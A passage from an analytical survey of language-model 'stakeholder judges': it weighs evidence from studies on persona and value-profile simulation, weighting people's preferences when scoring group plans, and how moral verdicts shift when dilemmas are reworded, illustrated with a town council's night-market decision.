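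β has to cover the largest error, so an average error of 0.93 would not justify setting it to 1. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows how errors in the judge affect the group decision.

The follow-up also limits the total length of the statements and works from whatever text people have written, with no example ratings. To check the judge under these conditions, Fish and colleagues used an online consultation about improvements to Bowling Green, Kentucky, a case close to the night market one. They chose 51 users who had each upvoted at least five of other people's comments and downvoted at least five. The judge used each user's own comments to predict how much that user would approve of five comments they had upvoted and five they had downvoted. For 84 per cent of users, the upvoted comments got the higher average score.

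This task is easier than predicting a single vote because it averages over ten. If the errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large for every user, a judge with this record would rank a single upvoted comment above a single downvoted one only about two thirds of the time.

Fish and colleagues tried two prompts. One asked the model for numerical ratings immediately, and the other asked it to list what a statement omitted or contradicted before scoring it. With each prompt, the model was right for 43 of the 51 users. But the size of the gap between its scores for a user's upvoted and downvoted comments had a correlation of only 0.13 across the two prompts. Fish and colleagues welcomed the low correlation because they wanted to use one prompt to evaluate the output of the other. For a council, it means two equally accurate judges could disagree about which residents feel strongly.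 The prompts differ too much to count as paraphrases, so this isn't evidence of prompt fragility in the strict sense.

They also noticed that the models tended to favour short, generic statements, so they had to score agreement and level of detail separately. A stakeholder judge with the same tendency might approve "a market that respects its neighbours" on behalf of people who would reject the actual plan.

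### Describing people by their values

A model can write the preference description from a person's past ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used one model, the encoder, to summarise in plain language the values behind some of a person's ratings. A second model, the decoder, used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. The encoder was an ordinary prompted model, but they trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

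They measured how much a description reveals about a person by how much it improves the predictions. The loss on one rating is −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the rating the person chose. If a decoder that knows nothing about the resident gives her actual verdict a probability of 0.5, its loss is 1 bit. If a decoder that has read her profile gives it 0.8, the loss is 0.32 bits, so the profile supplied 0.68 bits. A misleading profile that lowered the probability to 0.2 would raise the loss to 2.32 bits. The predictive information in a type of description is the average drop in loss on new raters:

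I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, description),

where X is the item, Y is the rating, and H is the average test loss of a decoder trained with that information.

The raw ratings were the most informative. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 per cent of the information the decoder could get from the ratings on each of the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. The decoder could not learn everything about a person from the ratings. The "raters" in the moral judgments dataset were individual values, rights and duties, so the evidence about people comes from the other three datasets.

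Demographic details such as age and gender generally improved predictions only a little, and most of the improvements were not statistically significant. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. A council that describes residents by age, sex and postcode can therefore expect weak predictions unless views on the proposal differ by those traits.

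Some of what the profiles capture may be a person's type. When Sorensen and colleagues assigned each rater to one of eight shared profiles, predictions of political opinions and toxicity ratings were about as good as when each rater had their own. On the other two large datasets, sharing profiles worsened predictions much more. If the night market divides the town into a few camps, a judge could score well by recognising the resident's camp while missing whatever sets her apart from it.

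Several profiles can also fit the same ratings. A resident who opposed a beer garden and a go-kart track may value quiet, dislike crowds or worry about traffic. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may guess. If it writes "values quiet" for a resident who actually dislikes crowds, the judge will wrongly accept a quiet but crowded event, and editing the profile's content would not reveal the mistake.

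### Do the ratings follow the profile?

A later experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing preference sensitivity. For each item, Sorensen and colleagues ran the decoder with 100 profiles and picked the two that produced the most different predictions. They then asked Gemini to match the two profiles to the two sets of predicted ratings. If the decoder were reacting to incidental wording, Gemini would do no better than chance.

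In one example, the question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. For a profile that expressed a strong belief in individual liberty, the predictions gave "moral" a probability of 92 per cent. For a profile that put the collective good above individual needs, they gave "immoral" 94 per cent. Gemini matched profiles to predictions correctly in 80 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and in more than 90 per cent on all four large datasets.

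This is good evidence that large differences in the predictions usually have the direction that the profiles imply. The evidence is weaker for typical differences, because the experiment used only the most extreme pair out of 100. A keyword-matching decoder could also pass the check, since the word "liberty" points to the right answer in the vaccine case. The check relies on another language model's prediction of what a believer in liberty would think. If both models share a stereotype, Gemini will mark a match based on it as correct.

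The models were only modestly accurate when they simulated a whole group. Sorensen and colleagues used 100 profiles to predict how often real raters would agree on an item. The predictions correlated with actual agreement but explained less than 20 per cent of its variation, partly because most items had only about five raters.

### Accuracy that does not come from the description

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave an early warning about simulated judges in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*. They gave models a description of a real person and asked which of two responses that person had preferred or given. GPT-4, the best model, averaged 72.5 per cent accuracy over four datasets, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

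That average includes 94.6 per cent on a dataset where one response openly reveals a trait from the description, so it mostly tests reading comprehension. The average for the other three datasets was about 65 per cent. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment still illustrates a problem that remains with better models.

Dong and colleagues repeated two of the tests with less information about each person. Combining their results for confident and unconfident answers gives the overall accuracy:

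| What GPT-4 knew about the person | Survey answers (OpinionQA) | Choices between chatbot replies (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 61.2% | 70.6% |
| Religion only | 58.8% | 72.7% |

On the chatbot replies, predictions were no more accurate with the full description than with religion alone. Dong and colleagues explain that one reply was often so much better that nearly anyone would choose it. On the survey questions, the full description added less than five points. A stakeholder judge could reach 90 per cent accuracy on a set of popular proposals even if the descriptions contributed nothing to its predictions. The tester can check for this by running the judge with no description, or with another resident's, and seeing how much accuracy falls.

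Dong and colleagues' remedy was to have the model rate its certainty from 1 to 100. On the survey questions, GPT-4's rating reached their threshold of 80 in only 16 per cent of cases. It was right in 80 per cent of those cases and 60 per cent of the rest. On a dataset about empathy, where the descriptions were least informative, only four of 506 cases reached the threshold. When the descriptions gave only a person's religion, the number of confident survey answers fell from 480 to 10, so GPT-4's ratings did seem to reflect when a description contained too little information. GPT-3.5's ratings were almost useless.

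They also had three crowd workers read the description and predict the answer for 300 of the survey questions. The majority answer was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for GPT-4. This suggests that much of the error came from too little information in the descriptions rather than from how GPT-4 read them. The workers and GPT-4 may still both have missed information that was there. A council could make the same comparison. If colleagues who read the resident's file also predict her verdict badly, a better prompt is unlikely to help much.

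### The form of the persona

Even when two prompts contain the same facts about a person, one may produce a more faithful simulation. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways to give a model a persona, combining three formats with three ways of conveying race and gender. The formats were a direct address to the model ("You are a Hispanic woman"), an instruction to think of such a person, and an interview in which the person states her gender and ethnicity. Race and gender appeared as ordinary descriptions, as labelled categories or through a name such as "Ms. Hernandez".

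Lutz and colleagues had five open models answer 100 US survey questions as members of eight demographic groups. They compared the models' answer probabilities with each group's real answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to make the two distributions match. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. When the prompt stated race and gender explicitly, the best model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average distance of 0.14 with a direct instruction and 0.12 with an interview. When the prompt used names instead, the rounded average was the same in both formats.

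The format had a much larger effect when the models wrote descriptions of themselves in character. All the prompts were in English, but when OLMo-2-32B was asked to think of an explicitly Hispanic person, it wrote 98.8 per cent of the self-descriptions in another language. With an interview format, it wrote all of them in English. Names and interviews also reduced stereotyped vocabulary in all five models. However, a name adds information, so replacing "a Hispanic woman" with "Ms. Hernandez" changes more than the wording. Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French.

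Two of the largest models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, matched the survey answers worse than random answering did. Llama was good at identifying the majority's answer, but in 88 per cent of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 0.999, while real groups are nearly always divided. A judge like this would be useful for predicting which side most retired residents will take on the night market, but it would wrongly show them as almost unanimous.

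### Sixty weighted values

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tried to reproduce such disagreement by giving the model a different set of values each time. They collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum and more than 50,000 verdicts on whether someone had behaved acceptably. They used the reasons people gave to build a list of 60 values, including honesty, privacy and tranquillity.

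For each topic, Russo and colleagues estimated how often people appealed to each value and used those estimates to draw random value profiles. In the prompt, they gave the model 60 values, each with an importance score between 0 and 1, and instructed it to base its judgment entirely on them. They drew as many profiles per dilemma as there were human verdicts, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the share from the model. If 70 per cent of people's verdicts and 50 per cent of the model's were "acceptable", the gap was 20 percentage points.

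The average gap was 22 points for the best method without value profiles and 8 points with them. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it fell from 31 points to 5. This is a large improvement, but a random judge could do about as well on the divided dilemmas. When 50 to 60 per cent of people agree, a judge that accepts with probability one half has an expected acceptance rate within 10 points of the human share, and about 5 points away on average. The profiles might therefore have helped by making the verdicts more varied, whether or not each verdict followed from its profile.

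Two other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The dilemmas were spread evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, so a coin flip would be off by about 25 points overall, not 8. Russo and colleagues also drew profiles in the same way from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, and these brought no improvement. But six categories offer less variety than 60, so profiles with the same numbers assigned to the wrong values would be a better control.

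The comparison is between groups, so a judge can match a group while getting every member wrong. If half the residents oppose the night market and half support it, a judge that swaps the two halves still has a gap of zero. Russo and colleagues estimated the value frequencies from all the human explanations in the dataset, so the dilemmas in the test had contributed to the profiles. They also did not change one weight while holding the others fixed. For the night market, a tester could raise the importance of tranquillity from 0.2 to 0.8, check that acceptance falls, and compare the new verdicts with those of residents who care that much about tranquillity.

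### Simulating one evaluator

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well a model can simulate individuals. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for either helpfulness or harmlessness and chose A, B or neutral. Each made 100 judgments per task, then watched a replay and explained their choices aloud. Given one to eight of a person's judgments, a model then predicted others by the same person.

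| What the model saw | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples from the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past choices and a record of clicks and reading times | 45.7% | 49.2% |

These figures are averages over four models and four example counts. In the best single set-up, examples with spoken reasons raised accuracy by 9.9 points for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness. He and colleagues also gave the model examples from a different person, which is the control that a stakeholder judge needs. These helped far less, so the gain came largely from information about the individual, not just from seeing how the task works.

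Yet the simulations did no better than a rule that always predicts a person's most common answer. On harmlessness, 43.9 per cent of human answers were "neutral", so a rule that ignores the content of the replies can still often be right. The person disagreed with the group on about a fifth of the items. On these, the model predicted the person's answer correctly roughly 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for picking one of the three answers at random.

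People who often disagreed with the others were also harder to simulate on the helpfulness task, with a correlation of −0.68 between disagreement and accuracy. This is a serious weakness for stakeholder judges, because a council has most to learn from residents whose views it would not have guessed. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Spoken reasons seem likely to remain useful, since a bare "no" to the market doesn't reveal whether the resident objects to the noise, the crowds or the closing time.

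### Correcting an average with real answers

If the council only needs to know how the town as a whole would rate the market, it can use a biased judge and correct the result. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine simulated ratings for everyone with real ratings from a sample that may be unrepresentative. Their estimate of the average rating is

θ̂ = (1/Nₜ) Σ μ̂ᵢ + (1/Nₛ) Σ α̂ⱼ(Yⱼ − μ̂ⱼ).

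The first sum covers the Nₜ cases the council wants to know about, and μ̂ is the human rating predicted from the simulated rating, the person's characteristics and the content. The second sum covers the Nₛ cases in the human sample. Each term is the difference between a real rating Y and its prediction, multiplied by a weight α̂ that is larger for kinds of people and content that the sample under-represents. The weights also allow for people who drop out without giving a rating.

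Suppose half the town is young and half is old, but 80 of the 100 people who answer the council's survey are young. The model predicts that 70 per cent of young residents and 50 per cent of old ones would accept the market, or 60 per cent overall. In the survey, 70 per cent of the young and 30 per cent of the old accept it, so the prediction is right for the young and 20 points too high for the old. Each old respondent gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the correction is 20 × 2.5 × (−0.2)/100 = −0.10, which lowers the estimate to 50 per cent. Without the weights, the correction would be −0.04. The raw survey average is 62 per cent.

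The method is called doubly robust because it needs only the predictions or the weights to be right. If the predictions are right on average for each kind of person, their errors cancel whatever the weights are. The correction also removes any bias in the predictions when the weights are right. For valid confidence intervals, the product of the errors in the predictions and the weights must shrink faster than 1/√Nₜ as the data grow, so moderate accuracy in both is enough.

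Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 300 chatbot conversations that people had rated for harmfulness from 1 to 4. They deliberately made the human sample unrepresentative and, in the main experiments, created the simulated ratings by adding controlled errors to real ones. The table gives averages over many levels of error and bias.

| Method | Average error, in points | 95% intervals that contained the true average |
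|---|---|---|
| Simulated ratings alone | 0.34 | 0% |
| Human sample alone | 0.10 | 0% |
| RePPI, an earlier way to combine them | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.02 | 86% |

The simulated ratings gave narrow intervals around the wrong number, and a larger simulated panel would only have narrowed them further. The corrected intervals still fell short of 95 per cent coverage, but they came much closer. In a further test with real models as judges, GPT-5's ratings correlated at only 0.43 with the human ratings but still helped. In another of the paper's three datasets, GPT-5 also supplied the "human" ratings, so those results provide little evidence about people.

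The correction assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike, whether or not they are in the sample. This assumption fails if the residents who most need sleep are also too tired to answer surveys and the council records only their age. The method also estimates only group summaries, such as averages. The council could use it to estimate that half the town would accept the night market, but not to determine whether the woman who lives above the square is in that half.

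## Judges scoring one plan for several people

A council has to approve or reject the night market for everyone, so it may give one judge the descriptions of several residents and ask for a single score. Such a judge has to estimate how satisfied each person would be with the plan and how much each person's satisfaction should count. If uᵢ is the satisfaction of person i and wᵢ is that person's weight, the score is

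R = Σ wᵢuᵢ,

where the weights add up to 1. A tester can check uᵢ by asking the person, as in the comparisons with real people. No one can check wᵢ that way, because it expresses a view about whose needs matter more.

Suppose the judge estimates satisfaction with the market at 2 out of 10 for the resident above the square and 8 for a stallholder. Both estimates stay the same across two versions of the proposal that differ only in wording.

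| | Resident's weight | Stallholder's weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.0 |
| Second version | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 |

The score falls by 1.2 points because 0.2 of the weight moves between two people whose satisfaction differs by 6 points. If both satisfaction levels had been 5, the score would have been 5 with any weights. Someone who saw only the two scores couldn't tell whether the resident's weight had risen or her estimated satisfaction had fallen.

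### Rewording the plan

In May 2026, researchers at Alibaba published a test of this problem with group travel plans. They expanded five real travel requests to groups of 2, 3, 5 and 8 people and wrote a high-, a medium- and a low-quality plan for each group, which made 60 plans. They then rewrote each plan in eleven ways, five times each, which made 55 variants per plan. Some variants changed the order in which the plan discussed the travellers, or moved the passage about a traveller the plan served badly. Others paraphrased the text or turned it into a list or table. All variants were meant to keep the same itinerary, prices and list of requirements met.

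The travellers' preferences also stayed fixed. In the night market case, this would mean rewriting the council's proposal and leaving the residents' descriptions unchanged. Three judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored every variant from 1 to 10 at temperature zero. They scored each original plan five times to measure how much their scores varied between runs.

For medium- and high-quality plans in groups of eight, the pooled variance across variants was 2.64 times the variance across exact repeats (about 1.6 times the standard deviation). Because the judges read each variant only once, the variance across variants includes repeat noise. If that noise was the same size for the variants as for the originals, presentation accounts for about 62 per cent of the variance across variants (1 − 1/2.64).

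One plan for three people shows how large the effect can be. The three were a photographer, someone with limited mobility and someone in a hurry to see the popular sights. Changing only the order in which the plan covered them raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Gemini gave identical scores to identical prompts, so random variation can't explain the change. DeepSeek's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orders.

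The variance grew with group size for medium- and high-quality plans but not for low-quality ones. That would make sense if the bad plans left nearly everyone dissatisfied, because weights matter only when satisfaction differs. But a breakdown that doesn't separate plans by quality shows a less regular pattern:

| Variance of holistic scores | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
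| Across reworded variants | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Across exact repeats | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Both variances were about a third higher for groups of eight than for groups of two, so their ratio hardly changed. Larger groups may simply be harder to score consistently. Each group size also had only 15 plans, based on the same five requests.

### How much of the variation comes from weights?

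The researchers compared four ways of scoring. In holistic scoring, the judge gives the whole plan one score. In rubric scoring, it scores five qualities, such as feasibility and fairness, and a formula combines the scores. In checklist scoring, it answers yes-or-no questions, including three about each traveller. In decomposed scoring, it estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately and states a weight for each.

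A rubric sets how much each quality counts but not how much each person counts, so a judge rating "constraint satisfaction" for four travellers still has to decide whose constraints matter most. The checklist did badly for a different reason: small changes in wording can flip a yes to a no. The variance of its scores doubled between groups of two and groups of eight, compared with a rise of 58 per cent for decomposed scoring with the judge's own weights.

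Drift in the judges' weights accounts for only about 2 to 7 per cent of score variance by the researchers' own breakdown, although they emphasise it as a source of instability. Removing all of it would reduce the standard deviation by less than 4 per cent. Most of the variation comes from estimating satisfaction. These figures apply to the weights that judges stated in decomposed scoring, and a holistic judge's implicit weights could drift more.

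Comparing the kinds of rewording doesn't clearly point to the weights as the cause either. In groups of eight, reordering the travellers produced a variance of 0.85, but an ordinary paraphrase produced 0.84. Reordering the travellers in the summary of who was satisfied produced 0.55, about the same as changing bullet styles and spacing (0.52).

Weight drift can still decide a close ranking. In one variant of a plan for five travellers, the judge's satisfaction estimates were 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. The judge gave more weight than usual to the two least satisfied travellers, which lowered the plan's score from about 4.4 to 3.7. A rival plan with a score of 4.0 would have moved from second place to first. The first plan was supposed to be high-quality and serve everyone, so the estimates of 1 and 2 may be mistakes too.

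### When satisfaction is known

In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) isolated how models weigh people's preferences against each other by giving them each person's ratings as numbers. In one case, two people had to choose one of five options. The first person rated option C at 1 and D at 4, and the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. Option C had the highest total, 10 against 8 for D, but D was better for the less satisfied person, who got 4 instead of 1. When told to combine the ratings in any reasonable way, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D.

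Du also tested 250 such conflicts without telling the models how to combine the ratings or who should decide. Each model received the abstract version twice and then the same numbers presented as a choice of restaurant or trip.

| Share of choices that changed | Identical repeat | Restaurant version | Travel version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
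| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

GPT and Qwen changed their choices 4 to 8 percentage points more often in the new setting than in identical reruns. Claude's choices varied so much between identical runs that the new setting added little further change. Some of the extra changes could be sensible, since people may care more about avoiding a miserable holiday than a disappointing dinner.

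When the prompt stated the rule, either the highest total or the best result for the less satisfied person, the three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. Older and smaller models were less dependable. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) found that accuracy began to fall when a group had more than 100 ratings and that the layout of the ratings affected it. A council can avoid this problem by having ordinary software calculate the total.

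Models can also leave the choice of rule to the user. When told that the user would make that choice, Du's models almost never picked an option in these conflicts. They explained which rule led to which result and asked which to use. Without that instruction, they picked an option at least 93 per cent of the time.

Models don't always follow an instruction not to weigh one consideration against another, though. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models pairs of answers to compare on five criteria. The models were to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and the prompt banned majority voting. In 1,345 cases where each answer was better on at least one criterion, the models still named a winner between 9 and 81 per cent of the time. Whenever a model picked the same answer regardless of which was shown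 first, that answer had won on more criteria. If the five criteria were five residents, such a judge would be siding with the majority against the council's instructions.

Models that reasoned before answering broke this rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the prompt omits. In 400 conflicts where the judge read actual answers and the prompt didn't specify the trade-off, GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption behind its choice 29.8 per cent of the time.

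Different judges also tend to apply different weights. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. With two judges excluded for strong position bias, judges that preferred different answers overall still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute contributed to a judge's choices. These weights differed considerably between judges but were nearly the same for two halves of one judge's data. Judges that preferred different answers also disagreed about facts, with only 64.2 per cent agreement on factual accuracy. The weights apply to qualities of an answer, so the result is only an analogy for how judges weigh people.

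### Fixing the weights before scoring

To fix this, the Alibaba researchers calculate the weights from the travellers' requirements before the judge sees any plan. A separate evaluation then estimates each traveller's satisfaction, using software to check facts such as prices where possible. A fixed formula combines the results, so rewording a plan can no longer change anyone's weight.

The weights are based on an idea from bargaining theory: people who give up more by joining the group should have higher priority. Measuring that sacrifice would require planning an ideal solo trip for everyone, so the method uses the difficulty of their requirements instead. A traveller's difficulty score dᵢ rises with strict requirements, softer wishes and conflicts with other people. The weight is

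wᵢ = exp(dᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(dⱼ/τ),

where a larger τ makes the weights more equal. The researchers illustrate this with three travellers and τ = 2:

| Traveller | Difficulty | Equal weight | Weight from difficulty | Satisfaction (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| C | 3 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The plan scores 0.72 with equal weights and 0.55 with difficulty-based weights, which make A's poor result more visible. With τ = 5, the setting used in training, the score would be about 0.64. Fixing the weights makes them consistent, but someone still has to choose τ and decide what counts as difficult.

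To test the effect on stability, the researchers kept the judges' satisfaction estimates and changed only the weights.

| Variance across variants | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Weights from difficulty, τ = 5 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For groups of eight, equal weights reduced the variance by 25 per cent, far more than the 2 to 7 per cent attributed to weight drift. The extra reduction probably comes from spreading the weight more evenly, which averages out more of the errors in satisfaction. If those errors are independent and equally large, giving two of eight people a weight of 0.25 each and dividing the rest equally among the other six produces a third more variance than equal weights, even if the weights never change. The more elaborate weights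 were slightly more stable than equal ones in groups of three, but no more stable in the other groups.

The researchers also used the four scoring methods as rewards for training a travel-planning model, with their own method in place of the judge's stated weights. They evaluated the results on 650 tasks from *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In that benchmark, group utility is the travellers' average utility minus a penalty for splitting the group, and group fairness is the lowest utility as a percentage of the highest.

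| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| Holistic score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| Separate estimates with fixed weights | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Only the last reward improved both measures. But it differed from the others in several ways, including the separate estimates and the software checks, so the fixed weights may have contributed little to the improvement. A fairer test would be to train another model with the same satisfaction estimates and equal weights. Neither measure accounts for whether a plan is feasible, and every model that Cheng and colleagues tested produced feasible plans in fewer than 12 per cent of cases.

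### What is at stake for each person

Fixed weights can ignore differences in what people stand to gain or lose. A satisfaction score of 2 on a scale of 1 to 10 could mean that the resident will lose sleep every weekend or that a passer-by finds the stalls ugly. If both people have the same weight, the two complaints count equally.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. They accept equal votes in important elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. In a decision about a night market, someone who lives above the square and someone who lives across town have unequal stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also hold that strong feelings alone don't justify more power. This is a problem for weights based on requirements, because a resident who submits a long list of demands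 could get more weight than one who writes only that she can't sleep.

Stakes also vary between proposals. The resident above the square has much to lose from a market there but almost nothing from one across town, so a single set of weights may not suit both. The council could set weights for each proposal from facts such as distance and hours, so that the weights can change when the plan changes but stay fixed when only its presentation does.

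A rule for combining people's views may not seem fair in every group. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026), 284 people evaluated restaurant recommendations for fictional groups. Their ratings of a rule depended on how preferences were distributed in the group, for example whether there was one dissenter or two opposing camps.

If the council can't agree on exact weights, it can specify a range. Pan and colleagues propose accepting a plan only if it wins under every permitted weighting. Suppose the resident rates closing at nine 6 points higher than closing at midnight, and the stallholder rates it 3 points lower. With a weight of w for the resident and 1 − w for the stallholder, closing at nine leads by 6w − 3(1 − w) = 9w − 3 points, so it wins whenever w is above one third. If the council agrees that the resident's weight should be between 0.4 and 0.7, closing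 at nine wins at every weight in the range. If the range is 0.2 to 0.6, the winner depends on the weight, and the council has to narrow the range before a judge can rank the plans.

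## Everyday moral dilemmas retold

The council could learn what the resident above the square wants from her own letter or from an officer's summary of it, and the two might contain the same facts but leave different impressions of her. Researchers who study moral judgment in language models face a similar problem when they retell a story and check whether the verdict changes. The models in their experiments gave their own verdicts on what someone did or should do, whereas a stakeholder judge predicts another person's verdict. The rates at which the models changed their verdicts may therefore not apply to stakeholder judges, but deciding whether two tellings have the same content is difficult in both cases.

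### Eleven versions of a forum post

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was to blame. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven edited versions of each post, and four other models judged them, producing 129,156 verdicts. These four models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. All four are far behind the strongest models of late 2026.

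Three of the edits changed the surface of a post by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one. Two retold the whole post, one in the first person without the forum's jargon and one in the third person. The other six added a cue for or against the narrator, such as a claim that friends agreed.

In one post, the narrator writes that an ex "gave me his old gaming chair cuz I needed one" and said to keep it after they broke up. In the third-person version, "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair" and told the main person to keep it. At least three of the four models changed their verdict.

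| Model | Posts on which three identical runs disagreed | Flip rate, surface edits | Flip rate, viewpoint edits | Flip rate, persuasive cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All models | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is within the models' own noise, but their noise figure is too high for this comparison. It is the share of posts on which three runs of the original did not all give the same verdict. They ran each edited version only once and compared its verdict with the majority of those three runs. If there are two possible verdicts, a fourth run of the original would disagree with that majority only a third to two thirds as often as the three runs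 disagree among themselves. The comparable noise would then be about 3 to 6 per cent on average, so the surface edits probably did have a small effect. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, where 7.3 per cent of verdicts changed after surface edits, compared with at most 2.6 per cent expected from noise.

Some of those flips may have been reasonable. In a post about body image, Gemini removed a "non-essential" sentence that gave the narrator's height, age and weight, and at least three models changed their verdict.

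According to the paper's abstract, 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas were robust to surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. Each dilemma had eight chances to flip, because four models each judged two viewpoint edits. If a single changed verdict was enough to count as a flip, and each verdict had an independent 5 per cent chance of changing at random, 34 per cent of dilemmas would flip by chance.

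### Which posts flip

Verdicts that blamed only the other person were the most stable, flipping 8.9 per cent of the time. The flip rate was 29.8 per cent when the model had blamed only the narrator, 50.6 per cent when it had blamed everyone and 54.0 per cent when it had blamed no one. The order of these rates is more trustworthy than their size, because they are too high to fit the overall flip rate of 12.4 per cent, and elsewhere the paper gives 30.2 per cent for posts where the model had blamed no one.

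A tester can identify many of the fragile cases before making any edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts 15 times each and measured how much the verdicts varied, using normalised entropy:

NE = −(1/log 5) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The value is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. If twelve runs blame no one and three blame the other person, it is 0.31. Depending on the model, a post with an entropy of 0.05 had a predicted flip rate of 15 to 25 per cent, and one with an entropy of 0.4 had a rate of 35 to 55 per cent.

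### More than the viewpoint changed

The 24.3 per cent flip rate for viewpoint edits doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint. The posts were already in the first person, so the first-person edit kept the narrator's viewpoint and mainly removed references to the forum. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Yet 21.3 per cent of verdicts flipped under this edit, compared with 27.3 per cent under the third-person edit.

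The prompts printed in the paper suggest another cause. With the retold posts, the models also received different instructions and answer labels, such as "at fault" instead of "You're the Asshole". Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so a model might correctly give different answers to the two questions. A cleaner test would change only the narrator and keep the question and labels the same.

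A separate experiment confirmed that instructions affect the verdicts. The models judged posts in three formats: verdict before explanation, explanation before verdict, and verdict first with the instructions moved to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the user's message. Agreement between these formats was 67.6 per cent according to the abstract, but 72 to 78 per cent in the detailed results for 100 unedited posts. Moving the instructions changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 per cent of Claude's. Reasoning at length raised the share of Claude's verdicts that matched in all three formats only slightly, from 67.8 to 69.2 per cent.

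Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than any edit to the story. Their sample makes this less certain, because it had equal numbers of the four main verdicts and so a much higher share of contested posts than the full collection, in which over half the verdicts blamed the other person. Either way, a tester should use one format for every version of a resident's description.

### Cues that backfire

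In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, asked for a cup of Earl Grey, and the narrator tried to talk her out of it. Three of the four models blamed no one. An edit meant to favour the narrator replaced the closing question, which asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the models then blamed the narrator.

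The table shows the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

| Edit | Flips towards blaming the narrator | Flips towards clearing the narrator | Share in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues against the narrator | 1,931 | 601 | 76% |
| Cues in the narrator's favour | 1,404 | 938 | 40% |
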